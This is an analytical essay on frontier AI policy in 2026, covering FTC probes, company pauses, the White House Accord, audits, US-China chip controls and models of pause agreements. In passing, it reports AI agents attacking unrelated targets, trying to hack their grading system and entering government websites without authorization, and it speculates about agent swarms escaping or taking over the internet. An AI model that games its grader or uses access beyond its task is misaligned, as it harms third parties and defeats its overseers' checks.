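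The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can already act against AI companies for deceptive or unfair business practices. A deceptive practice usually involves a misleading claim that matters to customers. An unfair practice causes substantial harm that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. In October 2026, the agency was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI for possible violations and had reportedly asked for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026). *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026) reported that later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said it had made similar demands of people at other AI companies.

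These powers could make safety promises more credible. If a developer tells customers that it tests every model for a certain danger and then skips the test, the FTC may be able to treat the claim as deceptive. The agency usually settles such cases with a 20-year order and can seek fines if the company breaks it. Anthropic has said that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

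But consumer law is poorly suited to slowing a race. Regulators mostly enforce it after the harm or the false claim, against one company at a time. A company that stays vague about safety is harder to accuse of deception, which is also a weakness of SB 53. A danger that arises during training, before any customer has used the model, may not be a consumer matter. The FTC's role also depends on the president's priorities. In the December 2025 order, he asked it to explain when federal consumer law overrides state rules that make AI models alter truthful answers.

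Private lawsuits could fill some of the gap. According to Law360, a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The bill would help when a court can trace an injury to one company and that company can pay for it.

### What developers gain and lose by waiting

A developer with no federal rule to follow can release a model when it likes, which is especially valuable to companies about to sell shares to the public. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would voluntarily put safety ahead of the share price. Investors seem to think the new Congress could be expensive for technology companies. Smith links the election to a $2.5 trillion fall in the value of technology shares over the following days, although limits on data centers could explain part of that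 fall as easily as rules on models.

Waiting has drawbacks too. Companies in Europe knew what their duties would be but not when they would start. Companies in the United States have been unsure of both, which makes preparing early a worse investment. Suppose a developer can build a testing program now for $30 million, or in a hurry after a law passes for $50 million, and the program has no other value to it. If the developer knows what the law will require, building early is worthwhile when the chance of a law is above 60%. If only 70% of the early work would count under the final law, building early would save $35 million of the later $50 million, so the chance would have to be above 86%. If only half would count, building early is never worthwhile.

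A developer might therefore do nothing even if it was nearly certain a law was coming. The agreement among the December bills on government evaluation should make preparation more attractive, even if none passes soon. A published federal standard for tests, even a voluntary one, would do the same, because companies could expect a later law to build on it.

Careful developers probably lose the most from delay. They pay for tests, security and outside auditors that a rival can skip, and they have no federal rule that would let them check whether the rival is keeping its word. A company that thinks the danger is small gains from each month without a rule. Delay also exposes both kinds of company to the risk of a worse law. Schatz said that the Senate should return to Washington at once if a catastrophe happened before the election. If Congress wrote its first AI law in the days after a disaster,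 it would have less time to consult the companies than it had before it adjourned in September, and much less reason to listen to them.

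## Voluntary restraint and the White House Accord of September 2026

The United States has no federal law on frontier AI, so restraint there depends largely on what companies promise and choose to do. Since August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back work on new models, and on September 29 six companies signed a joint safety promise at the White House. The promise works like a common rule only while every company keeps it, so its effect depends heavily on how each company responds if a rival is less careful.

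### Company policies and careless rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a model needs once it reaches certain dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version has a competitor clause, which lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without "comparable safeguards". OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

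OpenAI's clause may discourage a rival from cutting a safeguard, because OpenAI could follow and shrink the rival's advantage. But it also lets safeguards elsewhere fall almost to the level of the least careful developer. Suppose three developers all have safeguards worth 8 on a hypothetical ten-point scale, and two of them have a clause like OpenAI's. If the third drops to 3, the other two may drop to anything above 3. To stay above it, they would need to know how strong the third company's safeguards were, which is hard to judge from outside.

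In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had committed to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. It rolled back this commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In the new policy, the company argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "that could result in a world that is less safe".

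OpenAI can use its clause only after a rival has released something dangerous, while Anthropic's argument applies whenever it expects others to continue, which in a race is nearly always. Rivals may never have fully believed Anthropic's old commitment to pause, since a company that pauses alone falls behind. Dropping it still did some harm, because the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's models stop only if each thinks the other might stop too, and a published commitment is one of the few things that could support that belief.

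Neither company's policy has been a good guide to its behaviour. In August OpenAI slowed work on a model, as its framework required, without using the competitor clause. Anthropic delayed training in November, nine months after giving up its commitment to pause.

### Amodei's three steps and the problem of competition law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had begun to speed up the development of its next generation. The second is the Hugging Face incident that summer, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. He fears that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

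He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Today's models are much better subjects for that research, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, every frontier company would host embedded evaluators, who would check whether it was keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step alone. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The first step would make the second more practical, since evaluators inside each company would shorten the detection lag.

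Amodei describes some of the coordination in the second step as "legally challenging" and says it will need government support. The obvious difficulty is American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. An agreement to hold back better models could look like one of these, and companies that joined could face prosecution or lawsuits from customers. A company that slows down independently does not have this problem.

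The legal risk depends on the kind of agreement. Gan notes that the Justice Department assesses qualifying joint ventures and work on technical standards under a "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits of cooperation against the harm to competition. Gan's model supports treating a limit on research differently from an agreement on prices, but it does not show that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. Companies that met to discuss safety could also learn about each other's launch dates and customers.

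Delay in Congress therefore leaves the country without a common rule and also leaves companies without clear legal protection if they try to agree on one themselves.

### The five principles for legislation

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, proposes five principles for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The table draws on the summary in *AI* (Parekh, 2026) and on *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

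| Principle | What a law would require | What Anthropic has done |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | Published risk reports, with some parts redacted |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with the power to block training or release | Invited METR to review internal data |
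| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Begun working with them |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help improve the next one | Adopted a 14-day wait |
| Pacing | No training or release past certain capability levels without matching gains in safety | Delayed its next model by at least six weeks |

The first principle would cover models that a company uses only internally, which the EU's AI Act may not cover. The fourth resembles the AI Futures Project's proposal to let only older models help with AI research.

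Anthropic's 14-day wait is much weaker than the one Amodei wants in law. If a company finished a stronger model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would let it use its newest model for capability research on 76 of those days. A 60-day wait would leave it 30 days, and with a 90-day wait it would always be one model behind. Anthropic can also still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait. Amodei calls his company's measures experiments, so Anthropic could drop them without breaking a promise.

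### What the other companies said

Altman, Elon Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the September essay within hours, according to Parekh. Jensen Huang disagreed. He is the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, whose sales depend on how much computing power the others buy.

Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, cites a Bloomberg report that Altman had already talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, though agreement might be difficult. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

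These endorsements cost the companies almost nothing, so what they have held back since August is better evidence.

### Who held back, and for how long

| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | OpenAI | Development and release of Astra, because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities |
| August 18 | OpenAI | Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run of that type until further notice |
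| Late September | OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models, and then the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model, from November to at least January, and general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve |

The training that OpenAI stopped in August was reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by earning rewards for successful attempts at tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a new monitoring system that adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it monitors. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot rule it out within 30 minutes, they should pause the work. A rival without such a system avoids both the extra computing and the pauses.

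The delays were short, however. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11, five weeks after announcing that it was slowing the model down. Later that month the company paused training for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The company's head of safety systems said that GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks, "didn't quite meet the bar".

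Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's example in August. Four days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need one if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that neither company was stopping. Amodei says that Anthropic's November delay was a precaution and that no particular incident prompted it.

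Six weeks is a substantial delay for a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months behind. It would use up almost half of a three-month lead. But it is short compared with the year or two that Amodei wants for safety research, since six weeks is only about a ninth of a year.

Nobody seems to have measured a slowdown at any of these companies. METR's assessment of Anthropic ended in October, so it cannot show what the November delay achieved. A company can also keep improving its methods while a large training run is delayed. Anthropic has made this less likely by moving more than 100 technical staff from capability work to safety and security, on top of dozens it had moved earlier. Google, Meta and Musk's xAI do not appear to have announced comparable pauses.

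Commercial and internal pressures may have made restraint easier. OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, and training less would have freed some for customers. Several of its senior safety staff had already left, and in August Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause.

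Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after it went public. Investors may have been reacting to other news, so one day's price cannot show what they thought of the delay. But the rise is weak evidence against the view that shareholders will always demand more speed.

### Can a worried company simply slow down?

David Sacks says the AI industry can restrain itself voluntarily, and in a narrow sense he is right. OpenAI and Anthropic needed nobody's permission to delay their models, and competition law did not prevent them from doing so.

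Gan's model can be used to estimate the possible benefits and drawbacks of a delay like Anthropic's. In this example, one of three racing companies stops capability research for six weeks at the start of takeoff and uses the computing power for safety research. The figures below combine Gan's model of the contest for the commercial prize with the pause formula from the companion paper, and assume that rivals do not react.

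| | Nobody pauses | One company pauses | All three pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a pausing company wins the prize | – | 31% | 33% |
| Chance of catastrophe | 75% | 72% | 66% |

Pausing alone is worthwhile for a company that believes these numbers. The pause raises its chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25% to almost 28%, an improvement of about 10%, and lowers the value of its expected later earnings by only about 4%. If the company instead thought the chance of catastrophe was 25%, the same pause would improve its chance of avoiding one by only about 2%, which would not make up for the lost earnings.

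Sacks's advice can therefore work for a company that is frightened enough, but it does not restrain a less worried rival, whose work could cause the same catastrophe. Following the advice also moves that rival closer to the lead. Anthropic gave the same reason for withdrawing its commitment to pause. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, made a similar point about OpenAI in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), saying that humans would need "more than a unilateral temporary pause" to stay in charge of their civilization.

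### Favourable rules and self-policing

Other critics suspect that the companies calling for rules want ones that suit them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that he supports regulation only when it gives Anthropic a competitive advantage. If everyone were required to adopt practices that Anthropic already has, Anthropic would have to change little. Karpf also observes that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the company's stock market debut.

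The November proposals fit this suspicion only partly. Anthropic already has some version of each of the five measures, but the legally required wait before using a new model would be at least four times as long as Anthropic's own. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also says that states should be free to go further in most areas and that companies should remain liable for harm even if they comply with the law. A company looking for comfortable rules would normally ask for the opposite on both points. A rule that helps Anthropic might still be good if it also restrains Anthropic.

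Karpf's objection to embedded evaluators is harder to answer. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the law requires those supervisors and backs them with heavy fines. A company can send away an evaluator it has invited. Pay is another problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn much less may hope to be hired by the company they are assessing, and if they earn as much, the money may come from the company's investors. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting scandal.

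METR's work at Anthropic gives some support to both sides. METR published an estimate of the company's acceleration that many readers found alarming, so access by invitation can produce unwelcome findings. But Anthropic decided which evidence to redact. A law could preserve this kind of access and have a public authority decide what to redact, which could still protect trade secrets.

Amodei also expects companies to improve each other's behaviour by example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits turn down other companies and cite a particular safety practice at Anthropic, he says, those companies become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic draws its rivals into both this race and the race to build AI faster, and that its safety standards are still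 far too low to make the trade-off worthwhile.

The method probably works better for testing and publishing reports, which a rival can copy with little disadvantage, than for slowing down. A rival that slows down loses part of its position in the race, and the prospect of losing a few recruits is unlikely to outweigh that.

### From voluntary review to the Accord

The government's first attempt to organize voluntary restraint was the early-access scheme in Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026. Officials briefed selected companies on a draft framework in early August. Axios reported that companies still did not know how to approach the government, how long a review would take, what officials hoped to learn or who would see the models. The framework also relied on terms such as "state of the art" model without defining them. By mid-August the government had not published the details.

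A company that submits a model to a review of unknown length risks a delay that a rival can avoid by staying out. It may still take part to keep officials' goodwill or to get help finding dangerous flaws. OpenAI told the administration in August that it was delaying Astra, so the companies were at least talking to the government. But OpenAI made that decision itself, and officials had no power to impose a delay on a company that disagreed.

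On September 29 the President and company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Amazon, which also develops frontier models, was not among them, and neither were any Chinese developers. Gan describes four layers of control that each company agreed to put in place:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats.
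2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The law firm Crowell & Moring has warned that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, although the Accord's commitments are about safety controls and not speed.

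*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary, and the agreement sets no penalties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories wrote that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington was considering this.

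Huang had opposed Amodei's call for a slowdown two weeks earlier, but the Accord contains no such call, which makes his signature easier to understand.

The layers could still catch problems. If a company's managers overlook a dangerous result shortly before a launch, an auditor who reports to a board committee gives the directors another way to hear about it. The main weakness is that every layer reports only within the company. The Accord does not require anyone to publish the audits or show them to rivals, so OpenAI could not use them to tell whether another developer had "comparable safeguards", and a company thinking of slowing down could not use them to check whether others were slowing down too.

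### What audits can change

Gan concludes that the Accord does not weaken any company's incentive to speed up. Making the four layers compulsory would not change this, because each company could still choose its own speed.

Audits could make development safer without slowing it. In Gan's model, if audits led every company to raise the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5% to 10%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 67.5%. If audits instead made safety research 25% more productive and companies did not speed up, the chance would fall to 63%. But the lower danger would lead companies to raise their research share from 50% to 61%, which would bring the chance back up to 66%. Across Gan's cases with more productive safety research, this speedup cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

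The model leaves out one way an audit could slow a company down. An auditor might find an AI system dangerous and persuade the board to hold it back, much as OpenAI's researchers did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Such delays would depend on what the auditor found and whether the directors listened. They would also affect companies with good auditors most, which gives other companies a reason to choose lenient ones.

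### The task force and the evidence so far

On October 4, five days after the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the *Washington Examiner*. The task force's order to hire outside auditors by December 31 gave the Accord's third layer a deadline. It also made that layer less voluntary, since companies that depend on the government for contracts or export licences have good reason to comply. The order does not limit how fast companies develop AI.

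By early December, there was little public evidence of compliance with the Accord. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but it had committed to them more than two weeks before it signed the Accord, so the Accord cannot have been the reason. Its delay in November also went beyond what it had agreed to at the White House. OpenAI began its pause in late September, about a week before the signing, after the discovery that its agents had entered government websites without authorization.

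The first clear test will be whether each company has an outside auditor by December 31. Even then, outsiders will need to know who chose the auditor, what the auditor was allowed to see, and whether the company held back a model because of the findings, none of which the Accord requires the companies to disclose.

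## United States policy toward China: changing chip controls and slow talks

No Chinese developer signed the White House Accord, and American politicians and company leaders often cite Chinese competition as a reason not to slow down. The US government could ease that worry by keeping China further behind, or by agreeing with China that both countries will hold back. Since 2025 it has tried both, changing its chip export rules several times and starting talks that have so far produced a dialogue and a plan for a warning channel.

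### How much time a lead buys

A country six months ahead of its rival can spend some of that time testing its models and studying how to make them safe, but a country with no lead falls behind as soon as it slows down.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country to the takeoff model that Gan used for racing companies. The follower country advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the spread of methods from the leader. Diffusion slows as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to copy. If the leader stops, the follower can therefore take longer to catch up than the time by which it trailed.

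Suppose diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month, and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. At constant speeds, the follower catches up after

ln(1 + *u*)/δ months.

Gan uses the AI Futures Project's figures of about six months for the lead and about a year for the catch-up time. Both figures can be right only if *u* is about 3.9 and δ is about 13%, which means that roughly 80% of the follower's progress comes from copying.

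A shorter lead may leave much less time before the follower catches up. If the follower kept pace only three months behind and diffusion stayed at 13%, about 60% of its progress would have to come from its own research. If the leader then stopped, the follower would catch up in just under four months.

### How far behind China is

Recent public estimates suggest that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are three to seven months behind the best closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) used benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, to calculate that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Kimi, made by China's Moonshot AI, is the strongest open-weight model. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the research group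 Epoch AI (October 2026) found a wider gap in cybersecurity.

Both estimates compare only models that people can already use, and American developers kept several others unreleased in 2026. Benchmark scores can also overstate the ability of a model trained on a rival's answers, as Anthropic says some Chinese models were. If unreleased models are counted, the American lead could therefore be longer than three months, but nobody outside the companies can measure it.

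### Chip controls that kept changing

Nvidia designs most of the best chips for AI. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but has repeatedly changed which ones China may buy.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The government requires a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, and sales stop |
| July–August 2025 | The government agrees to license the H20, and Nvidia agrees to hand over 15% of the revenue |
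| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department starts to review H200 applications case by case |
| November 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in other countries |

Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that a ban would give the Chinese market to Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wanted Chinese developers to stay dependent on American technology. Members of both parties in Congress thought the chips would help China catch up.

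The disagreement extended to the defence bill for fiscal year 2026. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, backed the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to serve American buyers before selling to China. The Senate included the act in its version of the bill, but Nvidia and the White House opposed it, and Congress dropped it in December 2025. The final law did restrict American investment in Chinese AI and chip companies.

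Under the earlier rules, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent time on one in another country, such as Malaysia. The latest rule addresses this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centers now need a licence to provide "significant" computing power from advanced chips to companies headquartered in China. Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States.

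The Commerce Department filed the rule on November 16, and it took effect three days later. The executive branch can therefore act on chips far faster than Congress acts on AI models, although this rule came four years after the first controls. Enforcement is another source of delay. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into diverted chips involving Nvidia.

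### How companies responded

Nvidia adapted its products to each version of the rules. After the 2022 controls it designed the H800, which stayed just within the limits. The government banned that chip a year later, and Nvidia then designed the H20. Chinese companies could buy each chip until new rules restricted it.

Chinese companies also stockpiled chips. High-Flyer, the investment fund behind DeepSeek, had acquired about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the controls began. DeepSeek also learned to train models with less computing power. In its technical report for DeepSeek-V3, published in December 2024, it said the final training run used 2,048 H800s and cost about $5.6 million. That figure excludes earlier experiments and the price of the chips.

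By the time the US government allowed H20 sales to China again, the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying the chip. In October 2025 Huang said Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Asia Times (2026) described a consensus among Chinese commentators that further curbs would only push Chinese firms toward self-sufficiency.

Repeatedly lifting and reimposing chip controls gives Chinese developers a reason to buy more Nvidia chips than they need while sales are legal. Each ban also makes them less willing to rely on Nvidia when sales resume, so Chinese chipmakers can count on customers even if their products are worse. A steady policy, whether strict or loose, would have avoided at least one of these effects.

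### Did the controls lengthen the lead?

The controls have probably left Chinese developers with less computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip bans, not money. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations scientific panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%.

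It is harder to show that this lengthened the lead. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model in four months, and Raschka's estimate almost two years later is three months. The two figures measure different things, but they give no sign that the gap has grown. The lead might have disappeared without the controls, but nobody can test that.

A large advantage in chips might produce only a modest lead. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so five times the computing power makes research only about 2.2 times as fast. The follower also gains from diffusion, which chip controls do little to stop.

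### American restraint while China races

A foreign rival changes the effect of Gan's common rule for the three racing companies. If American companies cut their research share to 0.06% while a follower raced at full speed, the United States would lose its lead after about 13.6 months. To keep the lead, American companies would need a constant research share of at least about 0.85%.

The table gives the chance of a catastrophe caused by either country when only the leader restrains itself.

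| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% |
| Caps assessed risk each month | 97% |
| Lets only older models help with AI research | 87% |
| Puts 2.5% of computing power into capability research | 57% |
| Puts 5% into capability research and 25% into safety | 41% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% |

The cap on risk makes the leader's development safer, but it slows the leader mainly in the late stages, when models are most dangerous. The follower then catches up at a high level of capability and adds its own risk for longer. Measures that slow the leader earlier work better.

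These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country completes takeoff, perhaps because that country can then protect everyone. If the follower continues and remains dangerous, the 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 99% to 94%, and most of the remaining danger would come from a country not bound by American law.

### What the two governments have agreed

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were uncertain how much such channels would achieve.

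Xi made a state visit to Washington in late September. The two governments set up the dialogue and agreed to create a channel, often compared to a nuclear hotline, for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and China calls it AI. Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits without mentioning limits on development. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

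Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader agenda on November 10. He expected the United States and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same article reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

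A week after Bessent spoke, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel could still be valuable in an accident. If an American company's agents escaped and attacked Chinese networks, a quick call might stop Beijing from treating the attack as deliberate. The channel would do little to expose cheating on a future agreement, because a government that was cheating would not use it to report its own violations.

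Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on basic safety rules, but other coverage gives this little support. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reported that the day's three-way meeting with Russia's President Putin produced no new agreement on advanced technology. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported continuing disputes over AI chips and export controls. On the same day, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

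The new chip rule also took effect that day, and China's commerce ministry had already expressed "strong dissatisfaction" with it. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says the National Security Council and the Treasury, which Bessent runs, wrote it, so it did not come from officials who opposed the talks. The administration seems to have chosen to pursue the lead in AI and the talks at the same time.

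China also uses export controls to apply pressure. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) describes how Beijing began requiring licences in April 2025 to export several rare-earth materials, which threatened factory production in the United States and Europe. Later that year, China and the United States each suspended some of their export controls as part of a trade truce, which now runs to January 10, 2027. Chip controls have become part of a wider trade negotiation, so developers in both countries have to guess how talks over tariffs and rare earths will affect the controls.

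### Global forums and the Manchester Compact

The United States has been less willing to negotiate in global bodies. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI. When the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, the United States sent a working-level adviser, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

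All 193 UN member states could take part in Geneva, but Tanner and colleagues report that the UN's mandate currently covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. In written consultations, governments ranked help with building AI capacity as their top priority, while most other groups ranked safety first.

Both powers are also building international coalitions. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. The American-led Pax Silica initiative, which has 24 signatories, aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Neither is designed to make the United States and China accept the same limit.

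Britain has proposed something closer to that. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China.

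| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US–China dialogue on AI | Agreed in May and set up in September |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September, with few public details |
| Sharing of testing methods | Announced by Bessent as an expectation |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Reported in November, with no clear terms |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed by Britain |

None of the agreed measures limits AI development. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so slow diplomacy could delay domestic rules as well.

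### Why a pause agreement could run out of time

A much stronger agreement would have both countries stop capability research and continue safety research. Neither would fall behind the other, so the pause could last longer than one the United States took alone. In Gan's model, a 12-month joint pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, and a 36-month pause lowers it to 2.3%, again if the danger ends when the first country finishes.

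Each country would be tempted to resume in secret. If the follower did so, the leader would have to discover it and respond before the follower caught up. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a secret program starts, the more chips it has. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after a year, and 5.7 months if it started after two years, even if the visible gap had not changed.

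Inspections have to be good enough to deter cheating and cheap enough for both countries to accept. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but if the other side finds out in time, both return to racing and the cheat gets 1. Let *q* be the chance of being caught in time. Cheating does not pay when

*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5,

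which requires *q* to be at least 32%. When there is less time to respond, inspectors must find violations faster to reach that level, and monitoring costs more. A country will pay at most 1.5, the difference between a joint pause and a race.

| Months into the pause | Time to respond | Cost of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
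| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

The cost of inspections passes 1.5 at month 18.9, when the time to respond falls below 6.9 months. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for inspections. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause from 2035 to 2040. That would need much cheaper monitoring or some other way to extend the agreement.

A slow government response shortens the agreement further. If the leader needs a month to restart its program after discovering a violation, the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and if it needs two months, to month 10.9. Having to wait for a divided Congress to approve a response could therefore cut much of the agreement's useful life, even before anyone cheats.

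Other terms would keep the agreement workable for longer. Halving the cost of monitoring makes it workable until month 31.8, while doubling the cost rules it out from the start. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and let inspectors verify it, the agreement is workable until month 25.5.

Delay before signing has a different effect, because Gan counts the time to respond from the start of the pause. If China were still equally far behind and its computing power were the same fraction of America's, a treaty signed a year later could begin with about as much time to respond. Waiting is harmful if the gap narrows or China's computing power grows faster than America's, since either would bring China closer to catching up on its own.

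The baseline may already be too optimistic. In it, the follower does research as if it had less than 2% of the leader's computing power. By the UN panel's figures, China has about a fifth of America's computing power. In the closest case Gan calculates, the follower would initially need 7.6 months to catch up, and the agreement works only until month 2.5. National totals are a rough guide to what one program could use, but they suggest that 18.9 months is a generous estimate.

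The payoffs are also invented. They rest on the assumption that overtaking the leader is valuable even for a short time, since in the baseline a leader that resumed on schedule would still complete takeoff first. Even when a pause is workable, racing remains an equilibrium, so the two governments would have to trust each other enough to begin one.

### Lead first, or agreement first?

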